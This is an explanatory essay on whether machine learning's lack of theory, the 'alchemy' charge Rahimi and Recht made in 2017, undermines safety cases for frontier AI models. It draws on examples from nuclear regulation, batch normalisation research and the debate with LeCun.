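# The Charge That Machine Learning Is Alchemy, and What It Means for AI Safety Cases

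## What is a safety case, and what does theory do in one?

A safety case is a document in which the developer or operator of a system argues step by step, from evidence, that people can safely use it for a stated purpose in a stated setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write one for their regulator. Since 2024 the idea has spread to artificial intelligence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find safety cases in the safety policies of the leading AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute.

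When machine learning researchers took up the idea of a safety case, they had not settled a dispute about their field's foundations. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht told their colleagues that machine learning had become alchemy, meaning that it relies on methods that work but that their users cannot explain. An engineer who argues that a reactor is safe relies heavily on knowing how reactors work. If the alchemy charge is right, someone who argues that an AI model is safe has much less of that kind of knowledge to use.

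### Networks, training and generalisation

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes machine learning as training a model on data so that it approximates a function. A function is any rule that assigns an output to each input, such as an animal's name to a photograph or a likely next word to some text.

The model is usually a neural network, which can be thought of as a very long formula. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple operation to each sum, such as turning negative values into zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. Large language models have billions of weights. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is noise.

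Training by gradient descent turns the noise into something useful. A program runs an example through the network and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the output was. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. That slope is the gradient. Every weight then moves a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

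The program repeats this an enormous number of times. No engineer chooses the value of a weight or writes a rule such as "do not explain how to make nerve gas". Developers get a model to refuse such requests mainly by more training of a similar kind, in which refusals score well.

Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Nearly everything of interest about a language model is generalisation, because users seldom type a message that appears word for word in that data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible messages of twenty pieces. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than anyone could test.

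A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A safety case must state the system's use and setting, which is hard to do for a general-purpose model. A reactor has one job, whereas people use a frontier model for tasks that its developer never thought of.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most writers define a safety case in words borrowed from a British defence standard. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, quotes the standard as saying that the argument and its evidence must together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. An example from the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) shows why the environment matters. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was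 dependable in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, its assumptions about its surroundings no longer held and the system failed catastrophically.

Claims are one of the three kinds of part in a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, gives a sample top-level claim that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition and run it for a set number of years. "Safe" and "current condition" are vague, so the operator breaks the claim into more precise subclaims, and keeps dividing those until the lowest-level ones are narrow enough to check.

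Evidence is the information that shows a bottom-level claim is true, such as a test result, an inspection record or a calculation. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and the lower claims to the higher ones. The argument is the easiest part to neglect, because a thick file of test results can look like a safety case even when nothing links the results to the claims. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors that evidence has no value until it is properly linked to a claim.

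A safety case depends on its argument as well as its evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for stricter safety cases, gives the example of a system whose developers use random tests to show that it is reliable. To trust the tests, one must know that the method for judging each outcome is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the software tested is the software that will go into service. Even good evidence for all three does not establish that the testing was sound, because something else might have gone wrong. The argument also needs the claim that testing can fail only in these three ways, and that claim needs its own support.

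With the extra claim, the step is deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be. Without it, the step is inductive, meaning that the lower claims make the higher one likely but it could still be false. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive if possible, and want a case's author to acknowledge the gap wherever a step is not. They also point out that whoever writes the extra claim is improvising a small theory of sound testing in the middle of a larger argument. They recommend setting out such theories separately, so that experts can review them and other cases can reuse them.

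### Where safety cases come from

The practice of writing safety cases began with a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England. The UK Parliament responded with a licensing scheme in 1959 and revised it in 1965. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* restricts reactors to licensed sites. The duty to write a safety case comes from the conditions of the licence, as the nuclear inspector Trimble (2001) explains in *A Regulatory View of Deterministic Safety Analysis in the Nuclear Industry*. Before that, industries had safety standards, but these were often codes specifying what to build. According to Kelly's *Safety Cases* (2011), industries lacked a systematic look at what could go wrong and a way of explaining it to the regulator.

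Other industries followed, often after disasters of their own. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the offshore oil requirement to the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railway requirement to 1994, when privatisation was breaking up the network, and the defence requirement to 1996. In aviation, air traffic services and British military aircraft have safety cases, but airliner certification does not require them, and airliners still have an extremely low accident rate. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation by safety case works better than regulation without it. Industries adopted the method because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it unstated. That is a fair but modest reason, and the existence of a safety case should not be treated as a sign of safety in itself.

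### A lift cable and a refusal

An empirical regularity is a pattern that people have measured and use for prediction without an accepted explanation of why it holds. A theory explains why a pattern holds and under what conditions it should fail. (Some of the safety-case literature uses the word more narrowly. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a theory is a reusable template for part of a case.) Both allow prediction and can be hard to tell apart in everyday use, but the difference matters when someone has to vouch for something nobody has tested.

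Suppose an engineer claims that a lift cable will hold 1,000 kg. She pulls three sample cables to that load and none of them breaks. The cable to be installed is not one of the three, so her claim is about a cable she has not tested. What people know about steel justifies her claim. The load a cable can bear grows with its cross-section. Steel rope wire breaks at roughly 1,500 newtons per square millimetre, and 1,000 kg weighs about 9,800 newtons, so about 6.5 square millimetres of steel would just carry the load and 65 would carry about ten times as much. The strength also depends on the alloy and on how the maker drew and heated the wire, which are the same for every cable of the make. She also knows that rust, great heat, a nicked strand or years of bending over a pulley would make the prediction unreliable, so she knows what to inspect and when to stop trusting the cable.

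Suppose a developer claims that a language model will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Testers ask it in ten thousand different ways, and it refuses every time. The next user will phrase the request differently, perhaps in another language or in the middle of a story. The developer has observed a regularity but has very little else to support the claim. No law comparable to the physics of steel connects the ten thousand phrasings to the next one, or identifies the conditions under which the refusals should stop. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small changes in the input to a modern network can produce chaotic changes in the output, and typically no formal theory guarantees the network's behaviour.

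It may seem odd that three tests should count for more than ten thousand. A measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, due to the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, helps to show why. Write c for the claim, e for the evidence, P(e | c) for the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) for its probability if the claim is false. The weight of the evidence is then

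[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The weight is close to 1 when the evidence would be very surprising if the claim were false, and close to 0 when the evidence would be expected either way. Suppose a cable of a make that is too weak would survive a test pull one time in ten. Three survivals in a row then have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the claim is false and 1 if it is true, so the weight is 0.998. For the model, suppose the claim is false because one phrasing in a million gets an answer. Ten thousand phrasings picked at random would still all be refused about 99 per cent of the time, so the weight is 0.005. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to figures, but the gap between the two results does not depend on the exact values.

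Three pulls would not reveal whether one cable in a million is weak, so a sceptic could fairly object to the comparison between the engineer and the developer. Only theory answers this objection. Metallurgists know the causes of weakness in steel cables well enough to look for them in the alloy, the factory's records and the surface of the wire. The engineer can therefore set aside the one-in-a-million cable for reasons independent of her three pulls. The developer has no demonstrably complete list of the reasons a phrasing might get through, and more tests of the same kind help only slowly.

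The ten thousand refusals are still decent evidence for a weaker claim, that the model refuses nearly all requests of the kind the testers tried, so long as real users ask in much the same way. The cable engineer's knowledge is imperfect too. She relies on a measured breaking strength for her steel, and she treats the metal as uniform, although under a microscope it is not. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) borrows a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin to say that a good model has to be "true enough" for its purpose, and may leave out or simplify a great deal. A theory could likewise support a claim about refusals without accounting for every weight in the network, but it would have to identify what makes a request like or unlike the ones in the test.

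Bloomfield also takes from Elgin an account of when a test result counts as evidence. A swatch in a tailor's catalogue is a sample of the cloth because it has the colour and weave it stands for. Likewise, a test result is a sample only if it shares the relevant features with the cases it represents, and somebody has to know which features those are. They are well known for steel, but two requests to a language model can look almost alike to a person and lead to quite different outputs.

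Engineers met a milder form of this problem in ordinary software. The National Research Council argued in 2007 that we can learn a lot about a physical object from a few tests because physical quantities vary continuously, so what holds at a few sample points also holds between them. Software lacks this continuity, since one changed character can send a program down a different path. The council proposed filling the gap between the tests and the claim with analysis, which for a conventional program means reasoning about code that people wrote and can read. A neural network's weights can also be inspected, but nobody wrote them to express a design.

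In a safety case, theory justifies drawing conclusions about what has not been tested from what has. As a rule of thumb for writing cases, *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) recommends using an established theory where there is one, presenting the results of applying it as the evidence, and claiming what the theory justifies. The same requirement applies in nuclear practice, where Trimble writes that one must have "a sound technical understanding" of a plant and its process to analyse its faults.

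In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone cannot give very high confidence in any critical system, and that assessors need a thorough understanding of how its critical components work inside. This demand may be too high for AI. The first version of the report described such near-complete understanding as "considered infeasible" for AI and machine learning. Rahimi and Recht had told their own field something similar, but Bloomfield and Rushby specialize in assurance, the work of giving justified confidence that a system meets a safety claim.

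Whether the alchemy charge is true, and still true after nearly a decade of further research, is a separate question from whether it matters for assurance. The charge could be accurate and do little harm if measurement alone can support the claims that a safety case for a frontier model has to make. It could also be partly out of date and still defeat a safety case, if current theory does not support the steps of the argument that depend on theory.

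## What did Rahimi and Recht say in 2017, and how were they answered?

Each year the machine learning conference NIPS, now called NeurIPS, gives a "test of time" award to a paper about ten years old. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won the 2017 award for *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. Rahimi, who worked at Google, gave the acceptance speech for both of them. He talked first about the paper and then about what had happened to the field since they wrote it.

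Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, a news report on the speech and its aftermath, he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. They also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to dismantle two thousand years of alchemical theory. The alchemists' wrong explanations matter as much to the comparison as their working techniques. A few days later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht wrote that they had meant the word only as a name for a way of working that gets practical results, not as an insult.

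### Random features

The prize-winning paper offered a faster way to train kernel machines, which were among the leading methods of the 2000s. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two examples are, and a kernel machine classifies a new example by its similarity to the training examples. Training normally involves a score for every pair of examples, or about 500 billion scores for a million examples.

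Rahimi and Recht replaced each example x with a list of D numbers, called features, each of the form

√(2/D) × cos(w · x + b)

where the program picks the weights w and the offset b at random, afresh for each feature. Multiply two examples' lists together entry by entry, add up the products, and the total comes out close to the kernel's score for that pair. The program can then fit an ordinary weighted sum of the features and never compute the pairs at all.

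More features give a closer match, but the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√D, so halving it takes four times as many. Rahimi and Recht proved that roughly d/ε² features, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to bring every pair of examples within an error ε at once, where d is how many numbers describe each example. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 before the logarithmic factor, so the proof guaranteed this error only with tens of thousands of features, though a few hundred worked in practice.

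The proof was correct. It showed that tens of thousands of features would be enough, though fewer might also be, and an engineer writing a safety case would be content with an error in that direction. But it did not explain why the method worked so well, so Rahimi and Recht looked for the reason. In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), they gave up imitating a kernel. They studied a network that passes its input through a bank of random functions and learns only the weight of each, and they bounded its error on new data directly. The gap between that error and the best such a network could achieve shrinks roughly as 1/√m + 1/√K, for m training examples and K random functions. On this account, some weighted sum of the features only has to classify well, which is a much easier condition to meet than reproducing every pairwise score.

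Rahimi told this story as an example of good practice. He and Recht had a working method and a theorem about it, but they still did not think they understood it.

### Gradient descent on an easy problem

His next example was a toy two-layer network with no nonlinear operation between the layers, so it multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. This is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, and standard linear algebra software can calculate the right answer. Gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, made quick progress on this problem and then stalled before reaching even a local minimum, a point from which every small step leads uphill.

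Rahimi had chosen a problem with a condition number of 10^20. The condition number of a matrix is the most it stretches any direction divided by the least. A high one tends to give the loss the shape of a long valley with steep sides and an almost flat floor. Gradient descent must take steps short enough not to overshoot the steep sides, and steps that short barely advance along the floor. In the simplest case, where the steep curvature is κ times the gentle one, each step covers about 1/κ of the remaining distance, so closing most of the gap takes about κ steps. At a million steps a second, 10^20 steps would take about three million years.

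A colleague objected that a condition number of 10^20 seemed high. The objection had some merit, because the usual number formats hold only about sixteen significant digits. *An Addendum to Alchemy* reports that Rahimi and Recht reduced the condition number to 10^5, saw similar behaviour, and published the code.

The example is weaker evidence for the alchemy charge than it looks, because textbook optimisation theory predicts slow progress in a long valley. Rahimi and Recht made a better point in the addendum. Practitioners adjust their models until gradient descent or one of its variants can fit them. The models they keep are therefore the ones that suit gradient descent, and a faster optimiser can leave those models with a higher error on new data. If so, gradient descent has an excellent record partly because people kept the models it worked on. Anyone who cites that record as evidence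 about a new model needs to check whether the new model went through the same selection.

Rahimi also gave three cases of training that broke after a trivial change to the software, and one of them did not survive scrutiny. A popular variant of gradient descent called Adam keeps a running average of the squared slope:

new average = β₂ × old average + (1 − β₂) × slope²

The usual value of β₂ is 0.999. A change in how the software rounded numbers had turned it into 1, so no slope entered the average, the average stayed at zero, and Adam divided by zero. The authors conceded that this was an ordinary software bug, but they stood by the remaining two cases. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. In those networks, the difference was enough to lead gradient descent to a very different solution.

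### Batch normalisation, photo sharing and health care

The example that stuck was batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015. A training program usually feeds examples through a network in small groups called mini-batches. For each quantity inside the network, batch normalisation subtracts the mini-batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread:

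normalised value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

output = γ × normalised value + β

Batch normalisation turns the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 into about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training also sets γ and β, so the network can restore another scale if that helps. Networks with batch normalisation train faster and can take larger steps. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues wrote in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) that most deep learning models by then used it by default.

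Ioffe and Szegedy explained the success of batch normalisation by "internal covariate shift". While a network trains, its early layers keep changing, so the later layers keep receiving inputs with a different spread of values and have to readjust. Batch normalisation was supposed to steady those inputs. Rahimi complained that nobody had defined the shift precisely, shown that batch normalisation reduces it, or shown that reducing it speeds up training. He did not object to the technique itself, and had meant to add that it works amazingly well. According to the addendum, he dropped that sentence out of stage panic, which made the passage sound more scornful than he and Recht intended.

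Rahimi then said that alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service. But the field had begun to build systems that govern health care and shape civic debate, and he wanted those to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

That line depends on how much harm a failure would do, and the same technique can fall on either side of it. Rahimi did not say how to treat the uses in between, or a frontier model, which may caption holiday pictures and then answer a question about chest pain.

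### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and had helped to develop the neural networks in question, answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison to alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that the theoretical tools had not caught up with practice, but denied that this was anything to be ashamed of.

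LeCun argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. His explanation was that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only when it has become practically important. On this view, the success of deep learning will eventually produce its theory, and blaming the inventors for the delay is like blaming James Watt for not being Carnot, the physicist who later worked out the limits of heat engines. If LeCun has the history right, it shows that people can build things before they understand them. He did not discuss the separate question of whether they can vouch for those things, or respond to Rahimi's remark about health care.

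LeCun also argued from the field's history. Some learning methods have a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, so gradient descent with suitable steps is sure to approach the bottom. The loss of a neural network has many dips, and nobody could guarantee that training would end in a good one. LeCun said that researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked well in many situations, and turned to methods they could prove things about. He counted random features among those methods, which was a dig at the prize-winning paper. He compared keeping to methods because they have a theory to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

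This is a serious objection to making proof a condition of research. It is a weaker objection to requiring that a system be understood before hospitals use it, because researchers can explore a method freely for years and still keep it out of uses where people could get hurt.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak discussed the streetlight comparison in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He thought LeCun was right in one sense, and recalled that Jack Edmonds, in the paper that defined efficient computation, had warned against letting any rigid criterion hold back practical algorithms. But Barak defended starting under the light when the aim is to understand the terrain, since researchers can begin with the simplest cases and extend the lit area from there. When he teaches cryptography, he compares the subject before Claude Shannon, and before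 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, to alchemy, and he gave it as an example of a field that outgrew that state. A commenter on the post said LeCun was attacking a straw man, a theorist who wants nobody to use what they do not fully understand.

### Rahimi's rejoinder

About six hours after LeCun posted, Rahimi published a short reply, *Response to Yann LeCun*, in which he wrote, "I don't think the problem is one of theory." He said that mathematics for its own sake would not help and that the problem was one of pedagogy. In his view, researchers talked about entire models and seldom about small building blocks, so their work looked like magic to newcomers. He wanted "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that would help people pass on what they knew. Retellings often omit this reply and tend to present the dispute as theory against practice.

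In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht made the same point at greater length. They thought the most important part of rigour was better experiments, like those a physicist runs to isolate one cause at a time. They objected to experiments run only to beat a benchmark, but they were not asking anyone to slow down. They also regretted the phrase "rigor police", which Rahimi had used for four colleagues with exacting standards. He had meant an inner voice, but some of the audience had pictured theorists policing other researchers. At least one listener, Abel, understood the speech as they had intended. In his notes on the conference, he took it as a call for more rigour in experiments and evaluation, and not necessarily for more theory. He suggested that researchers who train software agents by reward should ask not only which algorithm scores highest, but also how often an algorithm finds a really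 bad strategy, and why.

Rahimi's reply is milder than his speech. In the reply he complained that the skill is hard to teach, which is a nuisance for newcomers, whereas the speech's passage on health care was about the people on whom the systems are used. The complaint about teaching still matters for safety cases. Rahimi supposed that LeCun was so good at building deep networks because he had run more experiments than almost anyone. Knowledge gained that way may be real, but an expert cannot give it to an inspector as evidence.

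Rahimi and LeCun agreed that practice was ahead of understanding, that people should keep inventing and using methods they could not yet explain, and that someone should work on the explanations. LeCun told Rahimi to fix the situation if he disliked it, and Rahimi replied that the task had overwhelmed his small group and that his speech was a plea for help. Synced quotes Yiran Chen of Duke University, who tried to reconcile the two, as saying that their positions hardly contradicted each other.

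LeCun differed from Rahimi and Recht on what to hope for. He agreed that simple, general theorems are good, but warned that there might be none specific to neural networks, just as no general formula solves the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow or predicts the paths of three bodies that attract one another. The comparison is fair, because in those cases too the rules for each small step are known exactly but the long-run behaviour is hard to predict. Engineers still get approximate answers about fluids, and often know when an approximation will fail. Similar knowledge of neural networks could be enough for a safety argument, and LeCun's warning does not rule it out.

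### Speculation repeated as fact

In 2018 Rahimi wrote a short position paper with D. Sculley and other colleagues on the quality of experiments. They suggested that empirical rigour had not kept pace with empirical results, that this had in some cases slowed the field down, and that researchers' incentives were partly responsible. That summer two other machine learning researchers, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), gave the fullest list of concrete cases in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They described four bad habits: passing off speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change produced an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and choosing misleading words.

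Lipton and Steinhardt's leading example of speculation was batch normalisation. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed its benefit to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", their term for changes in the distribution of values inside the network, but they never settled how to measure such a change. A later paper nonetheless called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train. The name was also a problem, because statisticians already used "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and correct answers the same, which is not what Ioffe and Szegedy meant. Lipton and Steinhardt included embarrassing examples from their own papers, and they thanked both Rahimi and Ioffe for comments on their draft.

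They cited work by Melis and colleagues on the source of improvements in language models. A series of papers had credited better results to new network designs, when the gains came from more careful tuning of settings such as the step size. With equally careful tuning, a plain design that had hardly changed since 1997 beat the newer ones. The usual safeguard is an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure how performance changes. Careful checking can also show that a test does not measure what its name suggests. Chen and colleagues examined a well-known test of reading comprehension and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73 per cent of the questions, and that only 2 per cent required several.

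Their example of mathematics that impresses is the paper that introduced Adam. It included a theorem that Adam converges when the loss is convex, but people mostly use Adam on neural networks, whose loss is not convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam kept working, so people had evidently not been relying on the theorem. An irrelevant theorem would do more harm in a safety case, because an assessor might give it weight.

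Misleading words can do similar damage. Lipton and Steinhardt objected to a report of "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer because the program had matched doctors only on test images from the same source as its training images, whereas a dermatologist has to cope with unpredictable changes. They also noted that "generalisation" can mean success on held-out test data, on a different population, or in the real world outside the experiment. Someone who confuses these meanings will overestimate a system. A safety case that cites test results to support a claim about performance in a hospital moves from the first meaning to the third, and has to justify doing so.

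Most of the remedies Lipton and Steinhardt proposed take little effort. Authors should ask what worked and why, not just how well it worked, and should analyse errors, run ablations and check that a result survives a change of settings or data. Reviewers should ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job, because a paper that reports one useful idea and two failures deserves more credit than one that bundles three ideas. Authors should also ask whether they would trust their own explanation enough to make predictions or build a working system with it. An assessor could ask the same question about any explanation in a safety case.

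Lipton and Steinhardt took seriously the objection that a faster, sloppier process might make more progress overall. For example, the 2012 breakthrough paper on image recognition introduced several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary, but the experiments were so expensive that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it. Lipton and Steinhardt replied that many of the papers behind deep learning's success had been careful empirical studies, and that most of their recommendations would take a few extra days.

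### Testing the explanation of batch normalisation

By then Santurkar and colleagues had run the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi had asked for. They cited his speech and thanked him and Recht for comments. They trained a standard image-recognition network on small pictures in ten categories, and it reached 83 per cent accuracy with batch normalisation and 80 per cent without. In a third version, they added random noise after each batch normalisation layer and changed the noise's average and spread at every step. This made the later layers' inputs even less stable than in the network without batch normalisation. The noisy version still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, which it should not have done if the technique worked by keeping inputs stable. The same noise stopped the network without batch normalisation from training at all.

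A defender of the old explanation could reply that each batch normalisation layer removes some of the noise added before it. Santurkar and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on added noise, using a measurable definition of internal covariate shift. They computed one layer's gradient, updated all the earlier layers, computed the gradient again, and called the size of the difference the shift. The difference is large if changes in the earlier layers greatly alter how the layer needs to adjust. Networks with batch normalisation had as much shift as those without, and often more. The contrast was sharpest in a purely linear network of 25 layers, which showed almost no shift without batch normalisation. With it, the two gradients were almost unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

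Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation instead makes the loss smoother. A gradient is accurate only at the point where the program computes it. On a rugged surface it soon becomes misleading, so the program has to take short steps, whereas on a smooth one it remains a good guide for longer. When they moved along the gradient and measured how much it changed, they found a difference of nearly a factor of 100 between the networks early in training. They also proved a bound on the slope of the loss with respect to a layer's outputs. In outline it reads

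(slope with batch normalisation)² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × [(slope without it)² − two terms that are never negative]

where σ is the standard deviation of the outputs and γ is the scale that training sets. The subtracted terms always help. The factor in front helps only if σ is larger than γ, which the researchers say is common in practice. The theorem compares two networks with the same weights at a single moment and does not follow a whole training run. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, presents a similar result with the same sort of caution, as something that holds in certain situations.

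Other ways of rescaling the values worked about as well, including some that made the layers' inputs less stable than in a plain network. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the success of batch normalisation might be "somewhat serendipitous". Ioffe and Szegedy had found an excellent technique while aiming at something else, which fits Rahimi's comparison with alchemy rather well. But a few months of ordinary experiments were enough to discredit the wrong explanation and supply a better one, so the ignorance he complained of existed partly because nobody had investigated.

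No single explanation has gained general acceptance since. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) points to a different mechanism, in which batch normalisation separates the length of a set of weights from its direction so that training can adjust each separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes work on networks with shortcuts around their layers, where batch normalisation seems to favour the shortcuts at the start of training. These ideas are compatible with the smoothness explanation and may be partial descriptions of the same thing.

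They mostly concern why training goes faster. Why normalisation also improves results on new data is a harder question, and it matters more for safety. Santurkar and colleagues could only guess that a smoother surface leads training to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, proved a version of that guess for a fairly broad class of networks. They showed how normalisation, combined with a routine shrinking of the weights, makes gradient descent drift towards flatter regions. Their theorem does not prove that flatter regions give better results on new data, a long-held belief from which they started. New proposals continue to appear. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025), for example, proposes that normalisation limits a network's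 capacity, meaning the range of functions it can fit.

Some textbooks still teach the original explanation despite the evidence against it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says that later layers must keep adjusting to changing inputs and that normalisation keeps those inputs stable. *Building a Neural Network from Scratch* (2026) repeats the claim but mistakenly calls the effect "covariance shift" instead of "covariate shift". Believing the explanation is harmless for someone training an image classifier, since the technique works either way. But it would matter in a safety case that predicted a network's behaviour under new conditions from the stability of its layers' inputs, because the noise experiment failed to find that link.

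## Who has repeated the charge, and do they mean the same thing?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy before Rahimi and Recht did. In the 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him to assess Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work there on intelligent programs. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus wrote a pessimistic report, which Newell and Simon vigorously criticised.

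### Dreyfus and the impossible goal

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared such promises with the results and found quick early success followed by stagnation. Newell and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus considered the field's clearest failure.

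Dreyfus blamed the method of the time, in which programs applied explicit rules to exactly defined terms. A chess program, for example, needs a definition of "danger". But whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and how far the game has gone, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A full definition is therefore circular, and a crude one leads to poor play. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this circularity by making an idea only as precise as the situation requires, and that a digital computer cannot.

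Dreyfus wrote that alchemists had got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt, and that this success kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. No chemical process can do that, and physicists eventually managed it by changing the atomic nucleus. Dreyfus likewise expected that machines would master language and everyday judgement only with "computers of an entirely different sort".

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of Dreyfus's arguments, and Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do. One beat the world chess champion in 1997, and they now translate well between many languages. He was arguably right about the method, at least for language, because today's translation programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. He also quoted a guess by the mathematician Claude Shannon that such tasks might need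 a computer whose "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That describes a neural network rather well, and is much of the reason people find neural networks hard to explain.

When Dreyfus used the word alchemy, he was criticising programs that did not work well, although their programmers could explain them line by line. The 2017 charge used the same word but was nearly the opposite, because the programs by then worked well and nobody could fully explain them.

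### Princeton, 2019

The Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019) is the agenda for a day of talks in Princeton, which the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora opened with an introduction to the alchemy controversy. Zachary Lipton and Joelle Pineau both spoke about how people do research, but they had different problems in mind. Lipton, whose list of bad research habits had appeared the year before, discussed flawed scholarship, including experiments that could not show a claim to be false. Pineau discussed software agents trained by reward. Their results could change with small details of the procedure, and other researchers often struggled to reproduce them.

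Shai Shalev-Shwartz argued that researchers did not understand fundamental properties of deep learning, and proposed studying simpler stand-ins for real networks and data. His complaint would hold even if every published experiment were flawless, because a careful team can firmly establish a pattern without knowing why it holds. Researchers can also run experiments carelessly in a field with excellent theory.

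LeCun also gave a talk, titled "The Epistemology of Deep Learning". He repeated his point that inventions come before their theories, and added the example of radio, which preceded information theory. He called trial and error a legitimate method but conceded that it was inefficient, and said that the task was to find the equivalent of thermodynamics for learning. Robbert Dijkgraaf, the institute's director, chaired a panel at the end of the day. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, he later argued that science had entered a new era of alchemy and that this was a good thing.

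### Does science or engineering drive progress?

In 2022 the machine learning conference ICML held a debate on whether engineering, rather than science, would drive most progress towards AI. Cho (2022), in *My opening statement at the ICML 2022 Debate*, argued for science, the side the organisers had assigned him. He did not mention alchemy, but he gave some of the best evidence against the charge.

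One of his examples was the shortcut connection, which nearly all large networks now contain. To find the slope of the loss for an early layer, a training program multiplies together one factor for each later layer. Many older networks passed every value through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. Leaving the weights aside, the product over 20 layers is at most (1/4)^20, or about one part in a trillion, so the early layers learn almost nothing. A shortcut connection adds a layer's input x to whatever the layer computes from it:

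output = x + f(x)

The slope is then 1 + f′(x), which stays close to 1 even where f is nearly flat. Cho traced the idea to mathematical analyses of vanishing slopes by Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio in the early 1990s. He also pointed out that predicting the next word, which developers train language models to do, goes back to a 1950 paper by Shannon.

Researchers understood the problem that shortcut connections address before they had a good solution, whereas they introduced batch normalisation with a wrong explanation of why it works. So the alchemy charge is unfair to at least some of the field's standard techniques. But an analysis of vanishing gradients explains only why a deep network can be trained, not what it will do after training.

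### The refinery and the dam

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a similar distinction between training and its product in a talk in May 2023. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes him comparing training to alchemy, or to refining a crude material, in this case data. He was describing his work, not complaining about it. When the host asked whether ChatGPT had ever surprised him, since he had built it, he replied that OpenAI had built only the process that produced it, and that the result was "so mysterious" that one could study it for years.

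Rahimi's examples in 2017 mostly concerned how models are trained, including optimisers, batch normalisation and rounding, whereas a safety case is mostly about the trained model. Someone could understand every step of training and still be unable to predict how the model will respond to a particular user.

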